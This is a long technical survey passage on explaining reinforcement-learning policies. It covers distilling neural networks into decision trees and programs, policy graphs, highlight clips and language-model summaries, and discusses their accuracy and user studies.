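Even a tree with few nodes can be hard to understand. The cruise control tree has only 11 nodes because its questions contain formulas from physics, which help only readers who know them. In *Explainable Representation of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs using Decision Trees*, Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) turned policies that also depend on the past into small sets of trees. They could read the complete rules off the trees as a few English sentences, but found that these were not an intuitive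 explanation. In one case, the rules were to start by moving south and later turn east, then north, then west, and a person had to work out that the agent was going in circles.

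## Imitating neural policies with small trees and programs

A guarantee on lost value requires the probability of every transition and a finite list of states. Someone who wants to explain a trained neural network usually has neither. The state of HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that researchers often use as a test, consists of 17 measurements, such as joint angles and speeds. Dividing each measurement into only ten levels would give 10¹⁷ states. In a video game, the state may be an image, and nobody has a table of what follows each image.

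An engineer can still run the network, record its states and actions, and fit a small tree or program to the record. Any figure for agreement or value is then an estimate from a sample. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) measures agreement on 20,000 recorded examples not used in training. Perfect agreement on 20,000 independent samples could occur even if the tree and the network disagreed in about one state in 6,700, and states from the same episode are not independent. The sample also gives no evidence about situations that did not occur during recording.

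### DAgger

DAgger, which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011, deals with imitators that drift into states for which they have no examples. It works in rounds:

1. Run the original policy, record its states and actions, and fit an imitator to them.
2. Run the imitator and record the states that it reaches.
3. Look up what the original policy would do in each of those states.
4. Add these examples to all the earlier ones and fit a new imitator to the whole collection.
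5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several times, then keep the imitator that does best in a test.

The third step is tedious if the original is a person, but a neural network can give an action for any state with very little computation.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on the game Super Mario Bros., training imitators to copy a planning program. The planner always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so an imitator trained only on the planner's games had no examples of standing right in front of an obstacle and often got stuck there. More recordings of the planner did not help, because they contained no such states either. DAgger's early imitators also got stuck, but their games added the missing states to the training data, and later imitators learned to get free.

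DAgger's guarantee requires a "no-regret" learning algorithm, one whose average error over many rounds approaches that of the best single policy for all the rounds together. Bastani and colleagues point out that no such algorithm exists for decision trees. Even with a no-regret algorithm, the best available policy may be poor. For example, if no tree with 20 leaves imitates the network well, more rounds of training can't produce one that does.

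### VIPER

DAgger in its simplest form treats all wrong actions alike. VIPER, which Bastani and colleagues introduced in 2018, extends it by sampling from the collected states before fitting each tree, with probability proportional to the gap between a state's value and the value of its worst action. States in which a mistake could lose the game therefore appear more often in the training data, and the tree has more splits for them.

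VIPER takes the action values from the network's own estimates. For networks that output only action probabilities, it uses the logarithm of each probability in place of the action's value. A state's weight is then large whenever the network is nearly certain to avoid some action, even if that action would do little harm.

Weighting cells by the effect of a single mistake can also produce a bad tree. On the three-by-four grid without a penalty for steps, the gap is zero in all but two cells, so VIPER would train only on those two: the top right corner, where the robot should go up, and the cell beside the bad exit, where it should go left. A tree can separate them with one question, either "Is the robot in the last column?" or "Is it in the top row?" With either tree, a robot that starts in the top left corner repeats the same wrong moves forever, so it never reaches an exit and earns 0 instead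 of 1. A small penalty per step avoids this extreme case by giving every cell some weight.

VIPER's results in 2018 were good, although only some of the trees were small.

| Task | Network's reward | Tree's reward | Nodes in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 200 (maximum) | 200 | 3 |
| Simplified Pong | 250 (maximum) | 250 | 31 |
| Atari Pong | 21 (maximum) | 21 | 769 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,189 | 4,014 | 9,757 |

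In Atari Pong, DAgger, without VIPER's weights, needed 7,967 nodes for a perfect score. VIPER reached 20 points with 127 nodes and needed six times as many to gain the last point. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reported that VIPER's trees, though smaller than DAgger's, do not give the best performance for their size.

Bastani and colleagues mainly wanted trees that a computer could check. Few people would read their 769-node tree for Atari Pong, but a computer took less than three seconds per state to measure how far the state could change before the tree's action changed. For a neural network with the same inputs, a specialised verifier took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on each of four states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

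The trees were also easy to repair. In simplified Pong, where Bastani and colleagues had found a counterexample during a proof attempt, adding one question at the top of the tree fixed the problem as well as lengthening the paddle did. They could not attempt such a proof for Atari Pong because they had no model of how the game works, so the tree's perfect score there is only a test result.

### States that the original never visits

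Adding states that the tree reaches in its own play to its training data improves its play but makes it harder to use as an explanation. Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, point out that the original policy may never meet some of these states, yet they affect the tree's structure. A tree for Super Mario Bros. might have a branch for getting free from an obstacle, although the planner it imitates never got stuck at one.

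Li and colleagues' method, Dpic, uses only states that the original network visits. It chooses the tree's questions by how much reward each possible action would lose, whereas VIPER's trees distinguish only between right and wrong actions. In Pong, with trees limited to a size of 80, Dpic played about as well as VIPER, but the states it reached were much more like the network's. The statistical distance between the tree's states and the network's was 0.09 for Dpic and 0.34 for VIPER. When Li and colleagues trained VIPER only on the network's states, its score fell from 21 to −7.6.

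Li and colleagues also imitated a network that plays a commercial fighting game. A tree from plain imitation scored 188 points on average, a Dpic tree 191 and the network 194, differences well within the variation between games. But in choosing attacks, the plain-imitation tree relied mostly on basic facts such as the distance to the opponent, while the Dpic tree relied mostly on which stage of a combination attack the fighter had reached. Li and colleagues find the Dpic tree more reasonable, because an opponent can't fight back during an unbroken series of blows. This is a good argument about the game, but it doesn't show which features the network uses, and the two trees' scores are too close to settle that question.

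### Measuring readability without readers

Researchers often judge a tree's readability by counting its nodes, but they can't use that count to tell whether the tree is easier to follow than a formula. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) proposed two automatic measures of simulatability that work for any kind of policy. The time a computer takes to work out one action represents the effort of predicting that action, and the program's size in bytes represents the effort of reading the whole policy. A large tree can do well on the first measure and badly on the second, because each decision uses only one path through it.

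Kohler and colleagues produced about 40,000 imitators of existing networks in 16 tasks: eight classic control problems, four simulated robots and four Atari games. The Atari versions listed the objects on the screen instead of showing an image. The imitators were linear formulas, ordinary trees, oblique trees (which compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold) and very small neural networks. In the control and robot tasks, DAgger worked better than plain imitation. In the robot and Atari tasks, even the best imitation method performed worse than the original networks on average.

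Before measuring the policies, they rewrote each one as a plain Python program that performs one operation at a time. Without this step, policies of the same kind took about the same time regardless of their size. One of their examples controls the underpowered car in the valley by calculating three scores and choosing the action with the highest:

- Push left: 0.969 × position − 30.830 × speed + 0.575
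- Do nothing: −0.205 × position + 22.592 × speed − 0.63
- Push right: −0.763 × position + 8.237 × speed + 0.054

A reader has to do six multiplications to predict one action. At position −0.5, near the bottom of the valley, the program pushes in the direction the car is already moving, except at very low and very high speeds. This rule is easy to remember, but finding it in the coefficients takes some algebra.

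Earlier user studies found that people understand decision trees more easily than models with equations. The time measure also ranked trees ahead of neural networks. A neural network sometimes did better on program size than a tree with a similar number of parameters, which fits the argument that a compact network can be easier to read in full than a very deep tree.

This is weak support for the measures, because Kohler and colleagues did not have participants predict these policies' actions. A computer multiplies two decimals about as fast as it compares them, but a person takes longer to multiply them. The measures also don't account for whether a reader knows what the features mean.

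No kind of policy gave the best trade-off between reward and simplicity in every task. A small neural network did best in LunarLander and a tree did best in Pong. In LunarLander, policies could be made simpler up to a point without losing reward. No imitator solved Seaquest, a submarine game with 180 numbers in its state and 18 actions. Across the tasks, the number of state variables was the best predictor of both measures. This is partly because a linear formula needs a coefficient for every variable. Sixteen tasks are also few for such a comparison.

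### Pruning a large tree

Another way to get a small tree is to fit a large one and prune it. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, fitted trees with at most 1,024 leaves to ten networks and then pruned them. The table gives average rewards before pruning for eight of the ten.

| Task | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |
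| Walker2d, a walking robot | 3,917 | 1,815 |
| LunarLander with continuous actions | 262 | 236 |
| Cart-pole | 500 | 488 |
| Acrobot, a swinging two-part arm | −84 | −86 |
| MountainCar, the car in the valley | −101 | −102 |
| Swimmer, a swimming robot | 355 | 355 |
| LunarLander | 149 | 233 |

The trees lost little reward on several of the simpler tasks, but the HalfCheetah tree kept only 56% of its network's reward and the Walker2d tree 46%. Ringer and Tokic think the limit on leaves is the likely cause. VIPER's HalfCheetah tree is consistent with this, since it had almost five times as many leaves and kept 96%, but it imitated a much weaker network that may have been easier to copy.

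Ringer and Tokic's most successful pruning method counts how often test runs reach each node and removes the least visited nodes in batches. After each removal, it runs the shortened tree and keeps the cut only if the reward has not fallen too far. Otherwise, it splits the batch in half and tries removing each half separately. They added this check because some rarely visited nodes are crucial for the reward. The check can protect a branch that handles emergencies only if an emergency occurs during the test runs.

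Reward did not fall steadily as the trees shrank. In LunarLander with continuous actions, the trees earned these shares of the network's reward at selected steps:

| Leaves | Share of the network's reward |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 90% |
| 654 | 83% |
| 121 | 52% |
| 32 | 78% |

The tree with 32 leaves did much better than the one with 121. Some of the difference may be chance, because rewards varied greatly between episodes. Someone who picks the best tree from a long series should therefore test it again on new episodes.

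The method accepts cuts based on reward rather than agreement with the network, so the final score does not measure how well the tree explains the network. Ringer and Tokic acknowledge that the number of leaves may be a poor measure of readability, since a larger tree with clear features can be easier to follow.

### Sloping questions and continuous actions

An ordinary tree tests one feature at a time and gives a fixed action at each leaf. If the right action is a force that rises smoothly with speed, the tree has to approximate it in steps, with a leaf for each step. It also has to use steps to approximate a boundary between two actions that depends on a combination of position and speed.

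*ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, July 2026) fits a tree in which each question compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold, and each leaf has a linear formula for the action. The tree therefore doesn't have to approximate slanted boundaries or smoothly varying actions with a staircase of small steps. The method first runs the network and groups the states it visits, so that common situations do not dominate. It then samples states around the centre of each group and records the network's actions there. After fitting the tree, it drops features that make little difference, merges neighbouring regions that can share a formula, and improves the result with rounds of DAgger.

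For a version of the car in the valley with continuous force, ORCAID produced two rules that performed as well as the network:

- If any of three conditions holds, the force is 0.8 × position + 0.4.
- Otherwise, the force is 0.6 × position − 0.5 × speed − 0.9.

ORCAID scales position and speed to run from 0 to 1, so the first rule always pushes right and the second always pushes left. This is easy to grasp, but deciding which rule applies is difficult because the conditions are inequalities over weighted sums. ORCAID's models have fewer rules, but applying each one takes more arithmetic.

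In nine control tasks, ORCAID generally matched or exceeded the rewards of three other methods, including ordinary trees, usually with a smaller model. In HalfCheetah, an older rule-learning program called Cubist got slightly more reward, though the difference was within the margin of error. The size measure, as Lopez-Miguel and colleagues describe it, counts every feature at every leaf of an ordinary tree, even though each question in the tree tests only one feature. This probably exaggerates ORCAID's size advantage over ordinary trees. They also found that imitating the network's actions more closely did not always increase reward, because small errors can add up over an episode.

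Lopez-Miguel and colleagues asked six language models to rate how readable the explanations were. Their ratings favored ORCAID over ordinary trees in seven tasks and were evenly split in the other two. In the user studies that Kohler and colleagues cite, however, people understood trees more easily than models with equations. Weighted sums may be easier for language models than for people, so these ratings can't replace a test with human readers. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues leave that test for future work.

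They also tested whether the rules could expose weaknesses in the network. They mirrored a rule so that it applied to the opposite situation, and let it override the network there. In a task with two linked poles on a cart, this raised the network's return by up to 5%. The rules therefore helped to find situations in which the network could do better, without anyone needing to understand every coefficient.

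Engineers can avoid some sloping questions by giving the tree a combined feature. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) adds a feature that combines position and momentum as a classical controller does. One question about this feature replaces the series of questions needed to approximate a diagonal boundary, and a tree of depth seven still performs well. A control engineer would recognise the combination, but someone has to know the physics well enough to design it.

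### Short rules with unexplained terms

A tree can also be short because a neural network does most of the computation before the tree's first test. In the Atari experiments of Qian and colleagues, the tree first tests feature 13, one of 16 numbers that a network calculates from 28,224 pixel values. To predict an action from the screen, a reader would first have to run that network. Agreement, return and the number of leaves don't account for this computation.

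A tree can be very small and match a network perfectly, yet explain little. Suppose a network playing a game chooses between left and right, and its last step is to calculate a number that is positive when it will go left. The tree "If this number is positive, go left; otherwise, go right" has one question and matches the network in every state, but the reader learns nothing about what in the game makes the number positive.

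Formulas have the same problem. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) gives a rule for MsPacman that calculates the number of an action by adding small multiples of eight unnamed features to 7.37. Qian and colleagues acknowledge this "semantic opacity" and propose future work to give each learned feature a meaning.

Bastani and colleagues avoided the problem in Atari Pong by fitting their tree to seven measurements, such as the ball's position and speed. A player can understand a test of the ball's speed, but the network that the tree imitated worked from images, so the tree's tests may not correspond to anything the network calculates.

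Even a tree with meaningful features can be too large to read. The trees in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* use features such as the distance to the nearest target, but at a depth of 15, each agent's tree has about 1,800 questions.

### Training the tree directly

Engineers who want a readable controller can skip the neural network and train a tree by trial and error, but early attempts did poorly. Bastani and colleagues tested one such method on cart-pole, and it scored only 104 of 200 possible points after 200,000 episodes. VIPER's tree, which had one decision node, scored all 200.

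In *Conservative Q-Improvement*, Roth, Topin and colleagues (2019) grow a decision tree from a single leaf, adding a question only when it should raise the expected reward by more than a threshold. The threshold falls slowly while the tree stays the same and returns to its starting level after each addition. They compared this method with an older one, which adds questions whenever they might make the value estimates more accurate, on a task where a robot must reach a goal and avoid obstacles.

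| Method | Average number of nodes | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Older method | 194 | −75.7 |
| New method, tuned for reward | 20 | −18.6 |
| New method, tuned for size | 7 | −27.2 |

The smaller trees did better because a more accurate value estimate often doesn't change the best action. But one of the ten runs with seven nodes failed to learn a good policy.

Gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, makes many small adjustments to a model's parameters. This is difficult with a tree, because moving a threshold slightly usually changes no actions. Some methods train a "soft" tree that blends its branches and then convert it into an ordinary one, but the conversion can lose a lot of reward. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) introduced SYMPOL, which always uses an ordinary tree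 to choose actions. It treats the tree's yes-or-no answers as if they changed smoothly only when calculating the adjustments.

SYMPOL's trees average about 50 nodes, and Marton and colleagues report that these trees perform about as well as neural networks in most of their test tasks. Training can be unstable because a change to the question at the top of the tree can send many states down a different branch. SYMPOL therefore collects more experience before each update as the agent improves. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) reports that SYMPOL achieved much higher rewards than other tree methods in LunarLander and in balancing a pendulum with continuous force. Its advantage over imitation was smaller in some simple grid tasks, where a network is easy to copy.

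Marton and colleagues describe their method as free of "information loss", meaning that the tree they train is the one they show the reader. The tree can still earn less reward than the best possible policy. Like any policy that replaces a neural network, it also can't explain a network already in use.

SYMPOL trains a full neural network alongside the tree to estimate expected reward, and these estimates guide the changes to the tree. The finished tree gives the agent's actions exactly, but the reward estimates that led to those actions remain in the neural network.

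## Grouped states, selected examples and written summaries

Even a small decision tree gives an action for every state. Other explanations, such as a diagram with a few groups of states, some clips of the agent acting or a paragraph of text, leave readers to infer the rest of the agent's behavior. Such an explanation can be entirely true and still lead readers to expect things that the agent never does.

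### Graphs of grouped states

*Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) summarises a policy as an abstract policy graph. Each node is a group of states in which the agent takes the same action, and each arrow gives the probability that this action leads to another group. Unlike a tree, which gives only the current action, the graph also shows what comes next, so a reader can follow a plan through several steps or spot a loop.

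The method needs the policy, its value function and a record of transitions. It sorts the recorded states by action, then measures how much each yes-or-no feature matters within each group:

Importance of a feature = |average value with it − average value without it| × √(p × (1 − p))

Here p is the share of states in the group that have the feature. The method repeatedly finds the feature with the highest importance in any group and splits that group by that feature, until no importance exceeds a chosen threshold. It then counts transitions to get the probabilities. If 30 of the 100 recorded transitions from one group lead to another, the arrow between them gets 0.3. Computing time grows with the number of records and the square of the number of features, but not directly with the number of possible states.

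Value is only a rough guide to how the agent will behave. On the three-by-four grid without a penalty for steps, every cell is worth 1 under the optimal policy, so the method finds no feature important and stops after sorting the cells by action. This groups the same three cells together as the last leaf of the grid tree does, although the robot goes left in them for different reasons.

### A step that never happens

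Topin and Veloso use production tasks as test problems. In a simplified version of one task, an agent needs a frame and a bolt to make a product, and making a frame uses up a bolt.

| What the agent has | Action | What it has next |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Make a bolt | A bolt |
| A bolt | Make a frame | A frame |
| A frame | Make a bolt | A frame and a bolt |
| A frame and a bolt | Make the product | The product |

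An agent that starts with nothing always takes four steps. Suppose someone merges the states "nothing" and "a frame" because the agent makes a bolt in both. Every complete run passes through both states once, so half the transitions from the merged group lead to "a bolt" and half to "a frame and a bolt".

The merged graph still gives the right action in every state. But its arrows give an agent with nothing a 50% chance of holding a frame and a bolt after making a single bolt, which never happens. The graph also gives the agent a 50% chance of finishing in two steps and a 25% chance of needing more than four. The average of four steps is correct, so checking it would not reveal the mistake.

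The error arises because merging states can destroy the Markov property. What happens after the merged group depends on whether the agent already has a frame, and the graph no longer records this.

A low enough threshold would keep the two states apart. With a reward of −1 for every step but the last, "nothing" is worth −3 and "a frame" is worth −1. The difference is 2, so having a frame has an importance of 2 × 0.5 = 1. Topin and Veloso set the threshold to 1 and split states only when the importance is above it, so their published formula would leave these two merged. But they report consistently correct predictions in tasks without chance, so their program may have applied the threshold differently.

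Topin and Veloso also tested tasks with 15 items, or 32,768 states, in which using a part did not always consume it. Predictions of the agent's actions became steadily less accurate for steps further ahead, without a sudden drop. In tasks with 32 to more than a billion states, the number of nodes in the graph grew more slowly than the number of items. They conclude that a graph's size depends more on how many steps the task takes than on how many states it has. They had chosen tasks that take about two steps per item, so this conclusion may not hold for policies with more complicated plans.

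### Training an agent to be easier to group

An engineer can also change the agent so that its states are easier to group. *ATA* (2025), short for Abstract-Train-Abstract, relies on the observation that graphs with larger groups tend to match the policy better. It groups states during training, which makes the later groups larger, and then builds the graph so that all the states in a group have the same action. The graphs had up to 26.63% higher fidelity than those of the best earlier method, and users' predictions became 35.7% more accurate on average, while the agents still earned competitive rewards.

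Some of this improvement may come from having a simpler policy to explain. The method also can't explain an agent that is already in use.

### Grouping states by path

States with the same action can be scattered across a problem. In *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2022) group states by the paths the agent takes between them and call the groups meta-states. Within each meta-state, they look for strategic states, which the agent tends to pass through on its way to other meta-states.

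In a grid with four rooms, the meta-states matched the rooms almost perfectly and the strategic states were the doors. Grouping states by action, as VIPER does, produced patches that were hard to describe. "Head for the door" leaves out the individual moves, but it is the kind of short-term goal that van Emden and Vellino thought people could both execute and understand.

To find the most likely path between two states, the method gives each transition a length equal to the negative logarithm of its probability. Adding lengths is then equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the shortest path is the most likely one. For every state, the method counts how many of the most likely paths out of its group pass through it. A door, for example, gets a high count because every path out of the room goes through one. The method picks states with high counts, giving priority to ones that are far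 apart.

Finding the paths between all pairs of states takes time that grows slightly faster than the square of the number of states. A million states have a trillion pairs. Luss and colleagues tested two shortcuts on a small version of Pac-Man:

- **Sampling:** They counted paths to only some of the states outside each group. This could halve the time for that count while moving Pac-Man's position in the main strategic state by less than one square on average.
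- **Looking only nearby:** They included only states within a few moves of the current one. Five actions allow 390,625 sequences of eight moves, but many sequences lead to the same state. The number of states grew as if there were only two or three choices per move, which gives at most about 6,600.

The short-term goal depends on how many moves ahead the method looks. When Luss and colleagues varied this number between three and six, Pac-Man's position in the main strategic state typically shifted by 0.7 to 1.3 squares.

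They also asked people to guess whether an agent's aim was to eat food or to hunt the ghost, and analysed 32 responses. Participants did better with strategic states than with a visual version of VIPER's rules, and they called fewer than 5% of the strategic-state explanations unclear, compared with more than 25% of the rule-based ones. But the question was about the agent's overall aim, and the study did not test how well people could predict the next move, for which action rules are more useful.

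### Choosing important moments

A summary can also show the agent in just a few well-chosen states. The usual measure of a state's importance is the gap between its best and worst actions:

Importance of state s = highest Q(s, a) − lowest Q(s, a)

As before, Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a once and then following the policy. For an optimal policy, this is the same gap that VIPER uses to weight its training data.

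HIGHLIGHTS, which Dan Amir and Ofra Amir introduced in 2018, records an agent's behavior, finds the most important states and shows each one in a short clip with the moments before and after it. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) defines such a summary as k sequences of l consecutive states, together with the actions taken in them. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV also varies the situations shown in the clips. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) used HIGHLIGHTS-DIV to select 20 clips from 300 episodes of a task in which an agent has to unlock a door.

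Researchers disagree about which states to show. Saulières found eight works that summarise a policy by its critical states, but they define "critical" in different ways. The *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) mentions one alternative, which is to use the entropy of the agent's action probabilities, a measure of how evenly its choices are spread. This can select very different states, because an agent may always take the same action even where the choice has no effect.

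Important states are not necessarily ones the agent is trying to reach. Luss and colleagues tested the measure on a Pac-Man agent that lost points for eating a power pill. The most important states were right beside the pill, because one wrong move there would lose points. A viewer might mistakenly think the agent was heading for the pill.

### How true examples can mislead

The grid robot shows how a summary of real behaviour can give the wrong impression. If the robot always starts in the top left corner and steps carry no penalty, the only cell it visits with an importance above zero is the one between the wall and the bad exit. A summary of the most important moments would therefore show the robot pushing against a wall.

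The clip would be genuine, but eight out of nine runs never enter that cell. The viewer would not see the robot's normal route, which goes down the first column and along the bottom row. The top right corner is just as important, but the robot never goes there, so no clip from these runs could show what it would do there.

Clips can also make a bad agent look like a good one. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents can have similar HIGHLIGHTS summaries if they act alike in important states, even when their overall abilities differ greatly. For example, a delivery robot that always gets lost may stop for pedestrians as reliably as one that always reaches its destination. If the summaries show different situations, the viewer can't tell what each agent would have done in the situations shown for the other. *I Don't Think So* therefore proposes choosing clips that show where the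 two agents would choose different actions.

### How viewers fill the gaps

Viewers have to generalise from the examples to states they have not seen. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, compared two ways of doing this. Viewers can imitate, by finding the most similar example and expecting the same action, or they can infer the agent's goal and then plan how to reach it.

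Lage and colleagues wrote one program to choose the best examples for each kind of viewer. They first tested the summaries on simulated viewers and then on 147 people, who predicted nine actions not in the summary. In one task, the agent chose drugs for patients with HIV, under disguised names. In the other, it moved around a grid of coloured tiles. The table gives the share of correct predictions.

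| Viewer and summary | Drug task | Grid task |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated viewer, matching summary | 67–78% | 78–100% |
| Simulated viewer, wrong kind of summary | 33% | 11–22% |
| People, summary for imitation | 45% | 38% |
| People, summary for inferring goals | 33% | 37% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 20% |

A set of examples that was almost ideal for one simulated viewer could leave the other doing worse than chance. In the drug task, 78% of participants described imitation and only one person described inferring a goal, which may explain why the summary for imitation worked better. In the grid task, participants used a mix of approaches, and the type of summary made no clear difference. The 20 people who clearly described inferring goals were right 66% of the time, compared with 27% for the 11 who described imitation.

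Some participants relied on features that the agent did not use. Although Lage and colleagues had told them that the grid agent responded only to tile colours, some thought it was trying to reach the centre of the screen. The examples were all correct, but they also fitted this wrong theory.

One response to this problem is to model the viewer's beliefs explicitly. A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* proposes a Bayesian method for predicting what the viewer will conclude from the demonstrations.

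### Teaching with wrong examples

A teacher can also correct the viewer's misconceptions. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) borrowed a technique from mathematics lessons, where pupils find and explain the error in a wrong answer.

In Narayan's study, participants learned the policies of two simulated robots from demonstrations, practice questions and feedback. One robot was a taxi that had to deliver a package and avoid mud when the detour was worth it. A control group predicted the robot's route, a second group also explained their predictions, and a third group corrected a wrong route. Narayan based the wrong routes on mistakes that many people had made in an earlier study, such as driving through mud that the robot would go around.

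None of Narayan's six hypotheses was supported. The groups did not differ clearly in accuracy, either immediately or a day later, or in how demanding they found the task. The two experimental groups improved slightly between the tests while the control group got worse. These differences could easily have arisen by chance, though Narayan suggests that explaining and correcting help people remember a policy. Only 39 people took part, and 30 of them returned for the later test.

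Most participants who gave explanations reasoned about the robot's rewards and costs, and they generally did better than those who copied earlier examples. This is weak evidence because only two people mainly copied.

### From policy to tree to text

A written explanation can tell readers how to generalise, which clips leave to the viewer. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, produce one in three steps:

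1. They use DAgger to fit a decision tree to the agent's behaviour.
2. For the decision in question, they extract the path through the tree, which is a list of conditions and an action.
3. They give a language model this path and a description of the task, and ask it for an explanation.

Zhang and colleagues' main test was a simulated rescue mission, in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. They wrote the agents' policies by hand, so they knew the real reason for every action. An agent following the "rescue" policy deals with rubble or victims as soon as it finds them, while one following the "search" policy explores every room first.

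The most revealing cases were those in which both policies gave the same action. For agents that followed the search policy, the language model GPT-4 identified the strategy correctly in 18 of 20 cases when it had the decision path. It got none right when it had a list of recorded states and actions instead, or when it had neither. Without the path, it described the agent as trying to rescue people, as most readers would. Its text reflected the usual behavior of agents in such missions rather than the behavior of this agent.

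In a study with 29 participants, the odds of correctly predicting the agent's next action were 4 times as high with the path-based text as with no explanation, 14 times as high as with text based on recorded states and actions, and 18 times as high as with a template that listed the conditions on the path. The last two kinds of text therefore appear to have been worse than no explanation.

Yet participants showed no clear preference for the path-based text over the text based on recorded states and actions. Some said in interviews that the state-and-action text did not fit the agent's strategy, but they still rated it as highly or higher because it could have been true of another agent. Participants also could not reliably spot invented facts.

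Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method's explanations may not give the agent's actual reasons. Their hand-written policies may also be easier for a tree to imitate than a neural network would be.

### How errors add up

Each step can introduce errors. Suppose that the tree is right for 95% of decisions, the language model describes the tree's path correctly 90% of the time, and readers understand the text correctly 80% of the time. If the errors are independent, all three steps are correct in 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 68% of cases. The figure falls to 65% if the errors never coincide, and rises to 80%, the accuracy of the weakest step, if they overlap as much as possible.

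A language model can describe a wrong path as fluently as a correct one. Readers see only the final text, so they can't tell where a mistake came from.

An explanation's accuracy at one step is also weak evidence of its accuracy at others. For rescue agents that were about to reach their immediate goal, GPT-4's explanations correctly identified the strategy and the goal in all 20 cases. But when GPT-4 had to predict the agent's next action from its own explanation, it was right in only eight. The decision path covered the current action and seldom contained enough information to predict the next one.

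Asking for a single explanation at a time can at least keep the text short. Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Why?*, describe a visual tool that uses a tree to answer three questions: why the agent took an action, why it did not take another, and when it takes a given action. Users choose which reasons to see, because showing all of them could be overwhelming. In their study, people gained a better understanding from the pictures than from an earlier method that answered in text.

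### Turning text back into rules

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* criticised policy summaries for lacking formal checks. In *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) formally check textual explanations by converting them into policies and running them.

Terra and colleagues' method records 10,000 steps of the agent's behaviour and converts each number into a level, such as "low" or "high". It then groups similar states that have the same action and turns the conditions they share into a sentence. A typical answer is that the agent tilts an antenna up when several conditions hold, such as interference below medium and signal strength between low and medium. The method uses a language model only to translate the user's question into a database query. They also tried using language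 models to write the answers, but the models left out data and made mistakes.

To test the text, the method treats each sentence as a rule. If several rules fit a state, each votes for its action, weighted by the share of matching records in which the agent took that action. If no rule fits, the method uses the closest rule.

With six levels per feature and adjusted thresholds, the rules matched an average of 81% of the recorded actions across four tasks, using about 22 conditions. With five levels, they matched 94% in MountainCar, the task with the car in the valley. Results were worse with only two levels. In the cart-pole task, the rules matched 73% of the actions but earned only 17% of the highest reward recorded for that task.

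Terra and colleagues also tested rules for controlling the tilt of mobile-phone antennas:

| Policy | Actions matched | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rules from an older text method | 72% | 10.54 |
| New method, two levels | 70% | 10.88 |
| New method, six levels | 80% | 10.10 |
| Original network | – | 11.08 |

The set of rules that matched the network least often earned the most reward of the three, so it would be the best replacement for the network but the least accurate explanation of it.

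These scores probably overstate how well a person could predict the agent from the text. Terra and colleagues tested the rules on the same records they had used to write them. The rules also contain information that the text leaves out, including the exact threshold for "low", the vote weights and the procedure for states that no sentence covers. Some texts give the same condition for two different actions. In MountainCar, the adjustment that produced the best match left an average of 3.5 such conditions out of about 19.

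### Summaries of whole logs

A language model can also summarise a long record of an agent's behaviour without a tree or rules. Admoni and colleagues are among the few to have directly measured how well this works. They recorded 50 episodes for each of seven agents in small grid worlds, used a simple program to put every observation and action into words, and asked GPT-4 Turbo to describe each agent's policy. The logs ranged from roughly 500 to 3,500 steps.

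Six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning watched two-minute videos of the agents and wrote their own summaries. The researchers then compared these with the language model's summaries, counting each partial match as half. The model's summaries covered 81% of the students' points, and the students agreed with 82% of the model's points.

Admoni and colleagues conclude that invented claims were rare. But the summaries lost almost a fifth of the possible marks for accuracy, and the experts may also have accepted some incorrect points because they had seen only a short video. All the experts rejected one claim, that an agent frequently checked for walls. A log of observations and actions can show that an agent turned before reaching a wall, but not that it was "checking" for one.

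Admoni and colleagues also compared the written summaries with HIGHLIGHTS clips in a study with 192 participants, and 75.5% preferred the text. But when participants had to match a summary to the right agent, neither format was clearly better for any of the three agents. For one agent, people who read the text were more confident but not clearly more accurate.

Some participants also thought the text gave the agent's reasons. One wrote about a robot that seemed to turn at random, "The summary explains why." But GPT-4 Turbo had only the agent's observations, actions and rewards to work from, so any reason in the summary was a guess that fitted the log.

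GPT-4 Turbo is old by December 2026 standards, and newer models may write more accurate summaries, but they still can't describe what is missing from the log. If an agent does something dangerous in one episode out of 1,000, the chance that at least one of the 50 recorded episodes shows it is only about 5%.
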